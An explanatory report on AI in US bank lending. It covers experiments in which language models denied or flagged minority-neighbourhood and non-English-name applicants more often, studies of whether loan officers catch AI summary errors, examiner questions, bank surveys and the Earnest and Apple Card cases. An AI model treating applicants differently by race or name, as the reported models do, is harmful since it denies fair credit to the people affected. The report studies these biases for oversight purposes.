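A model may read every figure correctly and still treat applicants differently. Researchers test for this by giving a model two applications that are identical except for a protected trait or a signal of one. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, varied the stated race and credit score in real mortgage applications. GPT-4 Turbo recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, especially when the loan was risky. Instructing it to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap.

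In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier work to several generations of models and also signalled race through names and locations. They again found disparities that simple changes to the prompt could reduce.

A later study, *Hidden in the Reasons*, casts doubt on relying on the prompt to prevent bias. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 8,373 mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each application appeared twice, once with data from its own neighbourhood and once with data from a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods but 34.0 percent of the same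 applications with data from mostly white neighbourhoods. Telling the models to avoid bias didn't consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost equal denial rates, but when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. A bank that compared only approvals would have missed this difference, which matters because applicants may use the stated reasons to decide what to fix before reapplying.

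The study tested small models, mostly from 2024, and its prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a bank could leave out. The paired neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income. The study is stronger evidence that a bank must test its own model and prompt than it is that current leading models have gaps of this size.

Toles and colleagues tested newer models on a task closer to summarising. They added deposits to a bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 15.7 percent of deposits from people with English names and 74.0 percent of those from people with non-English names. Four flagged every personal name written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Each deposit was labelled as a transfer through ACH, the US payment network, so little except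 the name suggested a foreign origin. In a lending summary, a note about "possible foreign deposits" could lead to extra questions for some applicants before anyone made a decision.

Most bias experiments measure approvals and interest rates because they are easy to compare. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) explains this choice and predicts that a model's bias in numerical tasks will also appear in its other work. That is plausible, but for credit memos it is still an assumption. A direct test would change the owner's name in a business loan file and compare which facts and caveats the summaries included. This test would miss any bias that didn't affect the text. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also looked for bias in the mechanisms behind a model's decisions, using 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts with names associated with Black or white people.

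### From public filings to small borrowers' papers

Language models probably make the same kinds of error on small borrowers' files as on public company filings, but the error rates measured on those filings don't apply to small borrowers. Public companies report in a fairly standard format, and Luo and colleagues gave their agents a guide to the available files and the reporting period. A small borrower's file may contain scanned tax returns, unaudited accounts and bank statements with cryptic transaction descriptions, and some documents may be missing.

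Public filings differ from the distributor's loan file most in how they present related debts. A public company's accounts normally include the companies it controls, so the group's debts appear in one place. The distributor and its related company have separate accounts. A low error rate on public filings is therefore weak evidence that the tool would report the full $3.6 million of exposure.

Lee and colleagues found that summaries of earnings calls kept more context and changed fewer decisions (24.9 percent) than summaries of written reports, which were longer. Summaries of small borrowers' files might likewise lose less because the files are shorter, provided the tool receives every document.

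FinSpread-Bench and MortarBench are the best guides to how accurately models handle small borrowers' files because they use the kinds of documents those borrowers submit. Companies have released stronger models since both tests, so current tools may make fewer mistakes. But neither test measured whether a written summary included a related company's debt, and it is unknown how often today's tools would miss the distributor's second company.

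## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

People who review AI advice catch some of its errors, mostly when they have information the tool lacks. A named approver protects a bank only if that person can recognise a bad AI summary. Lenders in field studies have usually improved on a credit model's recommendations, while paid online participants in laboratory studies have usually failed to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Almost all of this research concerns scores and recommendations, so it applies only indirectly to written summaries.

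Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes errors of commission, where people accept wrong output, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the AI also missed. An officer who accepts the distributor's coverage ratio of 1.41 makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks the related company because the summary left it out makes an error of omission.

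Reviewers can also reject good advice. Researchers call this under-reliance, or algorithm aversion when it comes from a general distrust of machines. Suppose the summary correctly warned that the distributor's ratio falls to 1.20 without the insurance payout, but an officer who had known the owner for years ignored the warning. The loan would still not go to the committee. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An officer who questions every summary or signs every summary does not meet that definition.

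### Lenders who could overrule a model

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) describes a randomised field experiment with 428 lenders. These were suppliers that sell goods on credit, not banks, and they were deciding how much each customer could owe them. All of them received a credit score and a recommended credit limit from the same machine-learning model. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half could also use a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit based on what they knew about the customer.

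According to the 2019 working paper *Machine + Man*, companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 percent more than the control group. Late payment by their customers fell by 13 percent more over the next two months. The improvement came from customers that were private companies without social media accounts, about which the model probably had little data. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider worsened payment but increased sales orders.

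This is good evidence that lenders can add private information to a model's output, but weaker evidence that they catch errors, because the researchers measured payments and sales, not whether anyone spotted a mistake in a score.

In two later field experiments, reported in *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) gave loan evaluators either limited or rich information about applicants, and either showed or withheld the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases where an evaluator corrected its mistake. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the rationale barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it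 helped them disagree in the right cases, because they could notice when the factors it highlighted contradicted each other.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only the machine's explanations. With both, they made significantly better decisions and showed less gender bias. An approver who receives a summary without the loan file is in roughly the same position as the evaluators who had only explanations.

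*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to commercial loan approval. It covers 18,490 small business loans that 24 loan officers approved at a Chinese lender in 2024. For each application, an AI system produced a due-diligence report recommending whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The officer then met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had handled the application, and made the final decision.

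The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI. But on about 43 percent of the loans, the officer's changes lowered the profit. Officers added more profit when their notes recorded facts that are hard to put into a model, such as children willing to help a parent repay. They added less when they came from the same hometown as the borrower.

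The comparison may overstate how well the officers did. On average they lent more than the AI recommended, and the researchers had to assume that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms. The data also exclude rejected applications, and the study doesn't record whether any of the AI's reports contained factual errors.

Human judgement may not be most valuable on complicated loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithmic and human underwriting in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable and had 6.8 percent lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the human results worsened as loans became riskier and more complex. Chen and colleagues likewise found that officers added least when the borrower also owed money to other lenders, though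 a bank might most want a person to check the summary in those cases.

### Volunteers who could not tell good advice from bad

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 paid online participants in the United States to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles based on real loans and estimated the risk of default in steps of 10 percentage points. Each estimate scored 1 − (*prediction* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. For example, an estimate of 30 percent for a borrower who repaid scored 0.91.

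Participants without advice averaged 0.757, while the model alone averaged 0.823. Showing participants the model's prediction closed 68 percent of that gap. Having them make their own prediction first and then revise it closed 82 percent. Telling them after each prediction whether the borrower had defaulted closed only 33 percent, because many began predicting risks of 0 or 100 percent.

The advice made people more accurate, but they didn't know when to trust it. Participants who felt more confident were no more accurate, and in two of the five conditions with advice they were less accurate. Participants couldn't reliably judge how well the model had performed on the loans they saw in any condition.

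These results look much worse than those from the field studies. Expertise may explain part of the difference, but so may access to information:

| Study | Reviewers | Information besides the AI's advice | Did they improve on the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers selling on credit | Their own dealings with customers | Yes, compared with suppliers given less discretion |
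| Wang and colleagues | Loan evaluators | Limited or rich applicant data | Yes |
| Lu and Zhang | Microloan evaluators | Smaller or larger volume of applicant data | Only with both rich data and explanations |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers | A meeting with the applicant, and documents on request | On average, but not on 43 percent of loans |
| Green and Chen (2019) | Paid online participants | The same seven facts the model used | No |

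Green and Chen's participants had no information beyond the model's inputs, so they had little basis for correcting it. A bank approver who sees only an AI summary has even less basis, because the approver hasn't read the file it summarizes. The results from amateurs may be a better guide to how well that approver would catch errors than the results from professional lenders who met the applicant.

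Accurate advice can also change how reviewers act on the same level of risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes a later experiment in which 2,140 online participants made simulated decisions about government home improvement loans and pretrial detention. A risk score improved participants' predictions, but in the loan task it also made them more reluctant to lend at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 percent. A lending summary that opens with a list of risks could plausibly have a similar effect even if it contained no errors.

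### When a reviewer makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

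People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study, the AI was right 73 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. At identifying birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

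Loan review probably includes tasks of both kinds. In the test of financial spreading described earlier, the best model was more accurate than human underwriters, so an officer who overrode its figures on instinct would probably add more errors than they corrected. But an officer who knows that the distributor's owner has a second company has an advantage over a tool that never received the ownership record. It would make sense to leave the first kind of task to the software and give people the second, but only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from statistically significant.

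Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions (*g* = −0.27) and somewhat better at creating content, though that gain wasn't statistically significant by itself. An AI tool may therefore help the analyst who drafts a credit memo more than the approver who relies on it. These experiments are old by AI standards, and their results varied so widely that the averages can't predict how a particular bank's reviewers will do.

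Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, so a more accurate tool can produce a worse joint result. For example, if a tool omits a related company from one summary in 200, an officer who reads ten summaries a week will encounter that error about once every 20 weeks, after checking roughly 200 files and finding nothing.

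### Explanations and the effort of checking

The studies differ on whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and participants in Green and Chen's 2019 study were no more accurate with them. Wang and colleagues' loan evaluators did benefit. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that could reconcile these results by showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

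That fits what the participants saw. Green and Chen's explanations listed the features that raised or lowered the predicted risk, but participants could not use them to check whether the prediction was right. Wang and colleagues' evaluators could see a contradiction within the rationale. The distributor's summary does not contradict itself, so an officer reading it would have no such clue.

Written explanations from the AI may also weaken experts' advantage. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors got 66 percent of those questions wrong and online participants 75.5 percent. Both groups relied too much on the AI, but the tutors less so. When the AI explained its label in text, without highlighting the relevant passages, the groups no longer differed significantly.

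The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Loan software can discourage corrections in the same way if reviewers can approve a loan with one click but must send the file back to an analyst to correct the total exposure.

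### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is one of the better-supported remedies for over-reliance. It produced the best results in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, although independent thinking may not be the whole reason. Participants in that group averaged 0.799 before seeing the model's prediction for a loan and 0.813 afterward, compared with 0.757 for those who never saw any advice. About three-quarters of the group's advantage was therefore present in their first answers. Green and Chen attribute this early advantage mainly to what participants had learned from the model's previous predictions.

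Medical research gives another reason for approvers to form a first judgement before reading the AI summary. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups combining clinicians and AI were more accurate than clinicians or AI alone because people and machines made systematically different errors, which cancelled out. An approver who reads the summary first may adopt the tool's errors and lose some of that benefit.

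Asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's output is harder with a summary than with a score. Green and Chen's participants could form a view in a few seconds from a profile of seven facts. A loan officer would have to read the file, which is the work the summary is meant to save. A quicker version might have the officer add up the borrower's debts from the bank's records before opening the summary, but none of these experiments tested anything like it.

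### Workload and accountability

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how working conditions affect loan officers. On average, officers' changes to the AI's recommendations added profit equal to 0.21 percent of the amount lent. In the two busiest hours of the day, 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m., this contribution fell by 0.23 percent of the amount lent, enough to cancel a typical gain. It was also lower on working days around national holidays and when an officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. The lender displayed everyone's progress on a large screen.

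The researchers believe fatigue explains the busy-hour result. They are probably right, but they didn't measure fatigue directly. It is also unclear from the lower profit whether tired officers accepted too much of the AI's advice or changed it badly. A bank needs to know which, because the two problems need different remedies.

On July 1, 2024, the lender began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. After this change made officers accountable for defaults, they made better use of what they learned about borrowers, and hometown ties harmed their decisions less. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion grew, and the fatigue effects were statistically significant only after the change. Pressure over loan quality may have made officers try harder but also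 trust their own judgment too much.

This study compared two halves of a year and was not a randomised experiment, and the lender also separated its loan approval and sales departments at about the same time. The policy also held officers accountable for defaults, which can take months to appear and depend on many things besides the quality of the review. The effect of holding officers accountable for the checks they made is less clear.

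Chen and colleagues treated an officer's request for documents that the AI had already processed, such as financial statements, as one sign of algorithm aversion. On loans where officers made such requests, their contribution was lower by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent. Taken at face value, this suggests that opening the source documents is a waste of time, which should worry a bank that wants its officers to look beyond the AI's summary.

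There are good reasons to doubt that interpretation. Officers may ask for documents when a loan already looks odd, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for all their other factors. More importantly, they measured profit relative to the AI's recommendation, not whether the documents revealed a mistake. An officer who found that a loan belonged with the committee would have done the job correctly even if the loan later made money.

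### Professionals in other fields

Studies of child welfare and university admissions show that professionals don't automatically follow algorithmic tools. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers at a child maltreatment hotline where a technical glitch sometimes made the risk-scoring tool show wrong scores. After the hotline introduced the tool, the workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they were less likely to follow it when the score shown was wrong. They didn't know about the glitch, so they were presumably relying on other information about the case.

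Equally defensible algorithms can give different predictions for the same applicant. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised field experiment in college admissions and found that these arbitrary differences mostly didn't change experts' decisions. This is reassuring if the experts judged each applicant on the evidence, but experts who ignored the algorithm altogether would have produced the same result.

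In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), transcripts of caseworkers' discussions showed that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If loan officers do the same, they will be worst at catching errors that make a borrower look ordinary. The distributor's summary contains such an error, reporting a failing ratio of 1.20 as an unremarkable 1.41.

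### A fluent summary with a missing fact

It is still unknown how often approvers notice that a summary has omitted something. In most of the experiments above, people saw some evidence about the case alongside the AI's recommendation. A summary can replace that evidence, and neither explanations nor citations show what the summary left out.

Fluent writing might make reviewers even less likely to catch errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also argues this but does not test it on readers. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office work in which people given fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Loan officers who feel similarly well informed may see little reason to open the file.

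The few results on generated text don't suggest an easy fix. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants had an AI model's help in predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. The researchers compared three versions of the task, including one that presented a language model's analyses one at a time to give participants a chance to reflect. They found no significant differences among them in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

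Labelling a summary as AI-generated could make readers more critical of it, but perhaps without helping them find errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes earlier experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false. An officer who generally dislikes AI text would mark down a complete summary as much as one that omits a debt.

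In a direct test, researchers would give loan officers real files with summaries, some complete and some missing a fact that changes the approval path. They would vary how much time officers had and whether officers could open the source documents. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, drew on experiments in which people make a judgement, receive more information and then judge again. The same method could show whether officers change their decision after seeing the full file. Researchers would need to count false alarms on the complete summaries as well as missed omissions, because an officer who sent every loan to the committee would appear to catch every omission.

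## What examinations, surveys and enforcement cases show

There is little public evidence of how US banks use AI in real loan files. Reporters have described what examiners ask, software companies and consultancies have surveyed banks, and regulators have investigated a few consumer lenders. None of these sources documents a case in which an AI lending summary changed who approved a loan, though there are good reasons such a case might not become public.

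### What examiners ask about AI

On June 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. The story, which The Daily Record ran as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), relies on three people familiar with the matter, who declined to be identified because the discussions are private. The OCC didn't respond to Reuters, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

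According to these sources, examiners asked banks to map how they use AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about client data, human oversight, contingency plans, and vendors and their subcontractors. All three sources said examiners wanted to know whether a bank had a "kill switch" for shutting a system down and who had authority to intervene.

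Only one source said that AI comes up in every examination. CIMCON, which sells AI governance products, presented this as established fact in *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026). It also added the FDIC to the agencies asking about AI, though Reuters had named only the OCC and the Federal Reserve.

The question about authority to intervene covers who can stop the tool, not who can approve a loan. The distributor's bank could answer it fully by naming a use-case owner who can turn the tool off, and the examiner still wouldn't learn that the tool's exposure figure had sent a loan to two officers when it should have gone to committee. The request to map AI in lending is more likely to reveal this, provided the bank lists its summarising tools as well as its scoring models and states which decisions depend on each.

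The sources said examiners were gathering information, not restricting particular uses, and were relying on existing frameworks such as model risk management, third-party oversight and consumer protection law. Model risk management is an odd choice for a summarising tool, because the April guidance excludes generative AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that the agencies should assess whether their guidance "is fit for the future".

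Some regulators had already conducted examinations focused on AI by May 2025, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Most regulators also told the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that AI outputs inform their own staff's decisions but are never the only source. Banks offer much the same assurance about lending summaries, though it means little unless the person deciding looks at the other sources.

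By October, the reported questions were less closely tied to individual loans. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI models. Examiners asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The story relies on six unnamed sources, and only two or three supported each of these points. The new questions were in addition to the earlier ones, so examiners may still be asking about lending.

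State examiners may matter more for the typical bank. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. In September, their umbrella group issued a guide listing questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Because the guide is public, state examiners' questions are easier to study than the OCC's or the Federal Reserve's, but the guide doesn't show how banks answer them.

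### What banks expect and what they already do

The most widely reported survey of 2026 found that 76 percent of banking executives expect AI to make credit or risk decisions autonomously within five years. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 executives in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI systems to banks, commissioned the survey (Noto, 2026, *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*). The results came out in October, from answers collected in June and July (EconoTimes, 2026, *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*).

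The 76 percent figure is a forecast, and the respondents' banks may or may not act on it. Only 10 percent said that AI already makes autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and 25 percent expected this within two years. Respondents' reasons for limiting autonomous decisions included a lack of trust in data quality (79 percent) and regulatory or compliance concerns (77 percent).

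Even the 10 percent is hard to interpret. US banks have approved and declined credit card applications automatically for years, so one might expect a much higher figure. Perhaps respondents didn't count ordinary credit scoring as AI, or interpreted "at scale" strictly. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that one bank in ten lets AI approve commercial loans.

The news accounts paraphrase the survey question instead of quoting it, and their paraphrases differ. Noto refers to "risk decisions", EconoTimes to credit or risk decisions, and Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, to risk and credit decisions. A bank that plans to automate only its fraud checks would count under the first two descriptions but arguably not under the third.

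Gibson also reports that 299 of the 300 banks said they use some form of AI in credit and risk decisions, counting older predictive methods such as machine learning. Of the 300, 82 percent used generative AI for decision-making and 41 percent used agentic AI. The 82 percent figure is the most relevant to lending summaries, but it could include anything from a drafted credit memo to a chatbot that helps a manager compare suppliers.

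The figure also covers 31 countries, not just the US. The survey had 300 respondents, fewer than ten per country on average, and the published accounts don't give separate results for American banks.

Individual banks have disclosed more concrete details about their use of AI. According to Noto, the Swiss bank UBS said in October that it had given employees more than 12,700 personal AI agents. JPMorgan Chase uses models it built to prevent fraud, help with software and spot risks, and for security reasons it limits what outside agents can access. Neither disclosure, as Noto describes it, shows whether anyone uses these tools to write credit memos.

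### How well banks say they govern AI

Eighteen percent of FT Longitude's respondents said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI models. Many of the other 82 percent may have partial processes. Noto omits "fully", which makes the result sound worse than it is.

Forty-two percent of respondents said their banks lacked kill switches, and 26 percent had no dedicated policy on AI model risk. Only 19 percent monitored in real time for drift, meaning a loss of accuracy as conditions change. Drift monitoring would help little with the distributor's loan, because a tool that never receives ownership records would miss related companies from its first day and show no decline in accuracy.

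Ninety-two percent of respondents said at least one model operated outside their bank's formal governance. Gibson describes these as large language models, while EconoTimes describes them as AI models in general and adds that, on average, a fifth of a bank's models were outside the framework. The difference matters because the tools that write lending summaries are language models. If Gibson is right, many banks have at least one language model outside formal governance, but that model may not be used in lending. It could, for example, draft marketing emails.

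SAS sells risk and compliance software, so it benefits from the findings that AI is nearly universal and that governance lags behind it. The answers may still be accurate, but they are executives' own descriptions of their banks, and nobody checked them against the banks' systems.

A figure from a second survey changed meaning as people repeated it. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, published the survey of 230 banking professionals in June 2026. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, suggests that nearly three-quarters of banks have neither safeguard. According to CIMCON, however, 72 percent of respondents picked either kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they were least prepared. A bank could be reasonably well prepared in every area and still have a weakest one. CIMCON also concluded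 that 72 percent of banks can't confidently say they could shut down a faulty model, which doesn't follow either.

*Banking insights* (2026), by the consultancy Grant Thornton, found that 18 percent of bank executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. This doesn't confirm FT Longitude's 18 percent, because a bank with working processes might still doubt that it could prove them to an auditor. Grant Thornton also found that 54 percent of banks were expanding AI across several functions, and that 62 percent reported greater efficiency. It sells audit and advisory services, so it too stands to gain from the gap it describes.

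SAS's *Study*, a press release about research by the market research company IDC, reports that 47 percent of banks face a "trust dilemma". They either underuse reliable AI because they distrust it or rely too heavily on AI that nobody has adequately validated. The figure combines these opposite problems, so it doesn't show how common each is.

The table compares what the four surveys measured.

| Survey | Respondents | Who funded or published it | Main figure | What the figure measures |
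|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT Longitude, June–July 2026 | 300 banking executives in 31 countries | SAS and Microsoft | 76% | Expectation of autonomous credit or risk decisions within five years |
| Wolters Kluwer, published June 2026 | 230 banking professionals | Wolters Kluwer | 72% | The area where respondents felt least prepared |
| Grant Thornton, 2026 | Bank executives | Grant Thornton | 18% | Confidence in passing an independent audit of AI controls |
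| IDC | Banks, within a global survey of 2,375 business and IT leaders | SAS | 47% | Too little or too much trust in AI, combined |

None of these figures shows how often credit memos include an AI summary, who checks the summary, or whether its numbers determine how the loan is routed. It would be useful to survey US lending managers on these three questions for the last ten commercial loans they approved.

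### The Earnest settlement

The most detailed account of a lender's alleged failings concerns Earnest Operations, a student loan company that isn't a bank. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office), contains the allegations. Earnest denied them and settled without a trial or any admission, so no court has decided whether they are true.

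Earnest's models scored each applicant and recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Written policy required a senior credit officer or the credit committee to approve any exception to the models' recommendations. In practice, according to the Attorney General, underwriters could override the models on both approvals and interest rates until 2018. They had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them.

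A five-page appendix to one policy listed factors to consider but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score implied a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. A single adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. In internal chats, employees worried that underwriters were misapplying adjustments.

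The other allegations concern the models' rules, the lack of testing, and the reasons Earnest gave to people it turned down.

| Area | What the Attorney General alleged | What Earnest agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones | Stop using that rate and school rank |
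| Automatic declines | Until June 2023, Earnest rejected applicants without at least a green card before considering whether they could repay | End the rule, test the remaining rules every year and put a named steward in charge of them |
| Human overrides | Underwriters departed from the model without the required approval or a record | Control overrides, document human decisions and keep the records for at least four years |
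| Testing | Earnest didn't test its models for disparate impact or check underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems | Test models every year and after events such as an update |
| Reasons for denial | Some notices gave the wrong reason or no specific reason | Find ways to validate each reason on every notice |

Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons for each notice from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that had affected decisions, such as some of the educational factors in the models, so employees chose other reasons and some notices gave the wrong ones. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had declined the application without being able to see how the model worked.

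Earnest's policy also called for the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met fair lending rules, but according to the Attorney General, the officer never received any.

CIMCON misleadingly writes that the model "was found to produce racially discriminatory loan terms" and that no human reviewer caught the problem. The allegations never led to a finding, and several concerned human reviewers. People had also chosen the variables and weights in the early refinancing model. The Attorney General's press release also emphasises AI, but much of the settlement concerns discretion, menus and missing paperwork.

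### What Earnest means for a bank

The settlement binds only Earnest, whose models produced scores rather than written summaries. Part of the settlement's legal basis has weakened because Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. But the Attorney General also relied on state consumer protection law, and the federal duty to give accurate reasons is unchanged.

The allegation about overrides is the most useful one for commercial lending. Earnest's underwriters allegedly departed from a model without going to the required approver. In the distributor's case, two officers followed a tool's figures and also bypassed the required approver. Both lenders had a sound rule about who decides, but the rule didn't ensure that the right person saw the file. An examiner therefore needs evidence that a bank follows its written approval limits, as well as the limits themselves.

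Earnest's new record-keeping duties suggest what an investigator would want to see. For each application, the company must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, and the outcome. It must keep documentation of its underwriting decisions for four years, compared with the 25 months Regulation B requires for consumer applications. For a lending summary, the nearest equivalents would be the source documents, the text the officer read, and a note of how the officer used it.

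The settlement's definitions would fit a summarising tool less well. Under them, human judgement counts as underwriting only when a person evaluates creditworthiness, and review done solely for income verification, document validation or data entry does not count. At the distributor's bank, an employee who checked the $2.7 million exposure figure might count as doing document validation, even though that figure determined who approved the loan. A bank that copied these definitions into its own policy could leave out the most important check.

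### The Apple Card inquiry

By contrast, New York's Department of Financial Services found that Goldman Sachs, the Apple Card's underwriter, had not violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The department began examining the New York-chartered bank in November 2019, after seeing complaints on Twitter that it gave women lower credit limits (Goodwin, *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA*, 2021).

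The department reviewed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Banking Dive reported that the department did criticize customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined trust in the decisions. During the inquiry, the companies changed a policy that required approved applicants to wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

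This is stronger evidence than the Earnest settlement on the question it addressed, because the department examined the data and published a conclusion. But it concerned automated credit card decisions in 2019, before banks had tools like today's language models, so it doesn't show that AI lending is generally fair, let alone that written summaries are accurate.

The method would also be hard to apply to lending summaries. An investigator can statistically compare outcomes for men and women across hundreds of thousands of card applications in a standard format. But a bank may make only a few hundred commercial loans a year, each with different documents. Because a summary may leave out the important fact, an investigator would have to reread the files.

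The Apple Card later led to a federal order against Goldman Sachs. In *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the CFPB found that the bank had misled customers about interest-free payment plans for Apple devices and about how it applied refunds. The agency ordered the bank to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty. The order did not concern lending decisions, so it is not proof that the card's algorithm discriminated.

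Neither the New York inquiry nor the federal order concerned an officer who approved a loan without authority. The Earnest case comes closest, but Earnest's alleged breach was ignoring the model rather than trusting it too much.

### Why a misrouted loan might stay hidden

The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that AI summaries don't misroute loans, since several things could keep such a case from becoming public. The first is that banks and regulators generally can't publish examination findings, which is why Reuters had to rely on unnamed sources even for the questions. An examiner who found the distributor's loan would probably raise it with the bank privately, and under the new rule might only be able to make a supervisory observation.

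Customers' complaints started the Apple Card inquiry, but a borrower that got its loan, like the distributor, has little reason to complain.

Most misrouted loans would also be repaid. If a tool sent 40 loans to the wrong approver and 2 percent of such loans defaulted in the first year, the bank would see fewer than one default on average. A bank investigating that default might reasonably blame it on the borrower losing a customer or having a bad season. Without a default, the bank would find the error only if a credit reviewer happened to choose one of those files and compared the summary with the ownership records.

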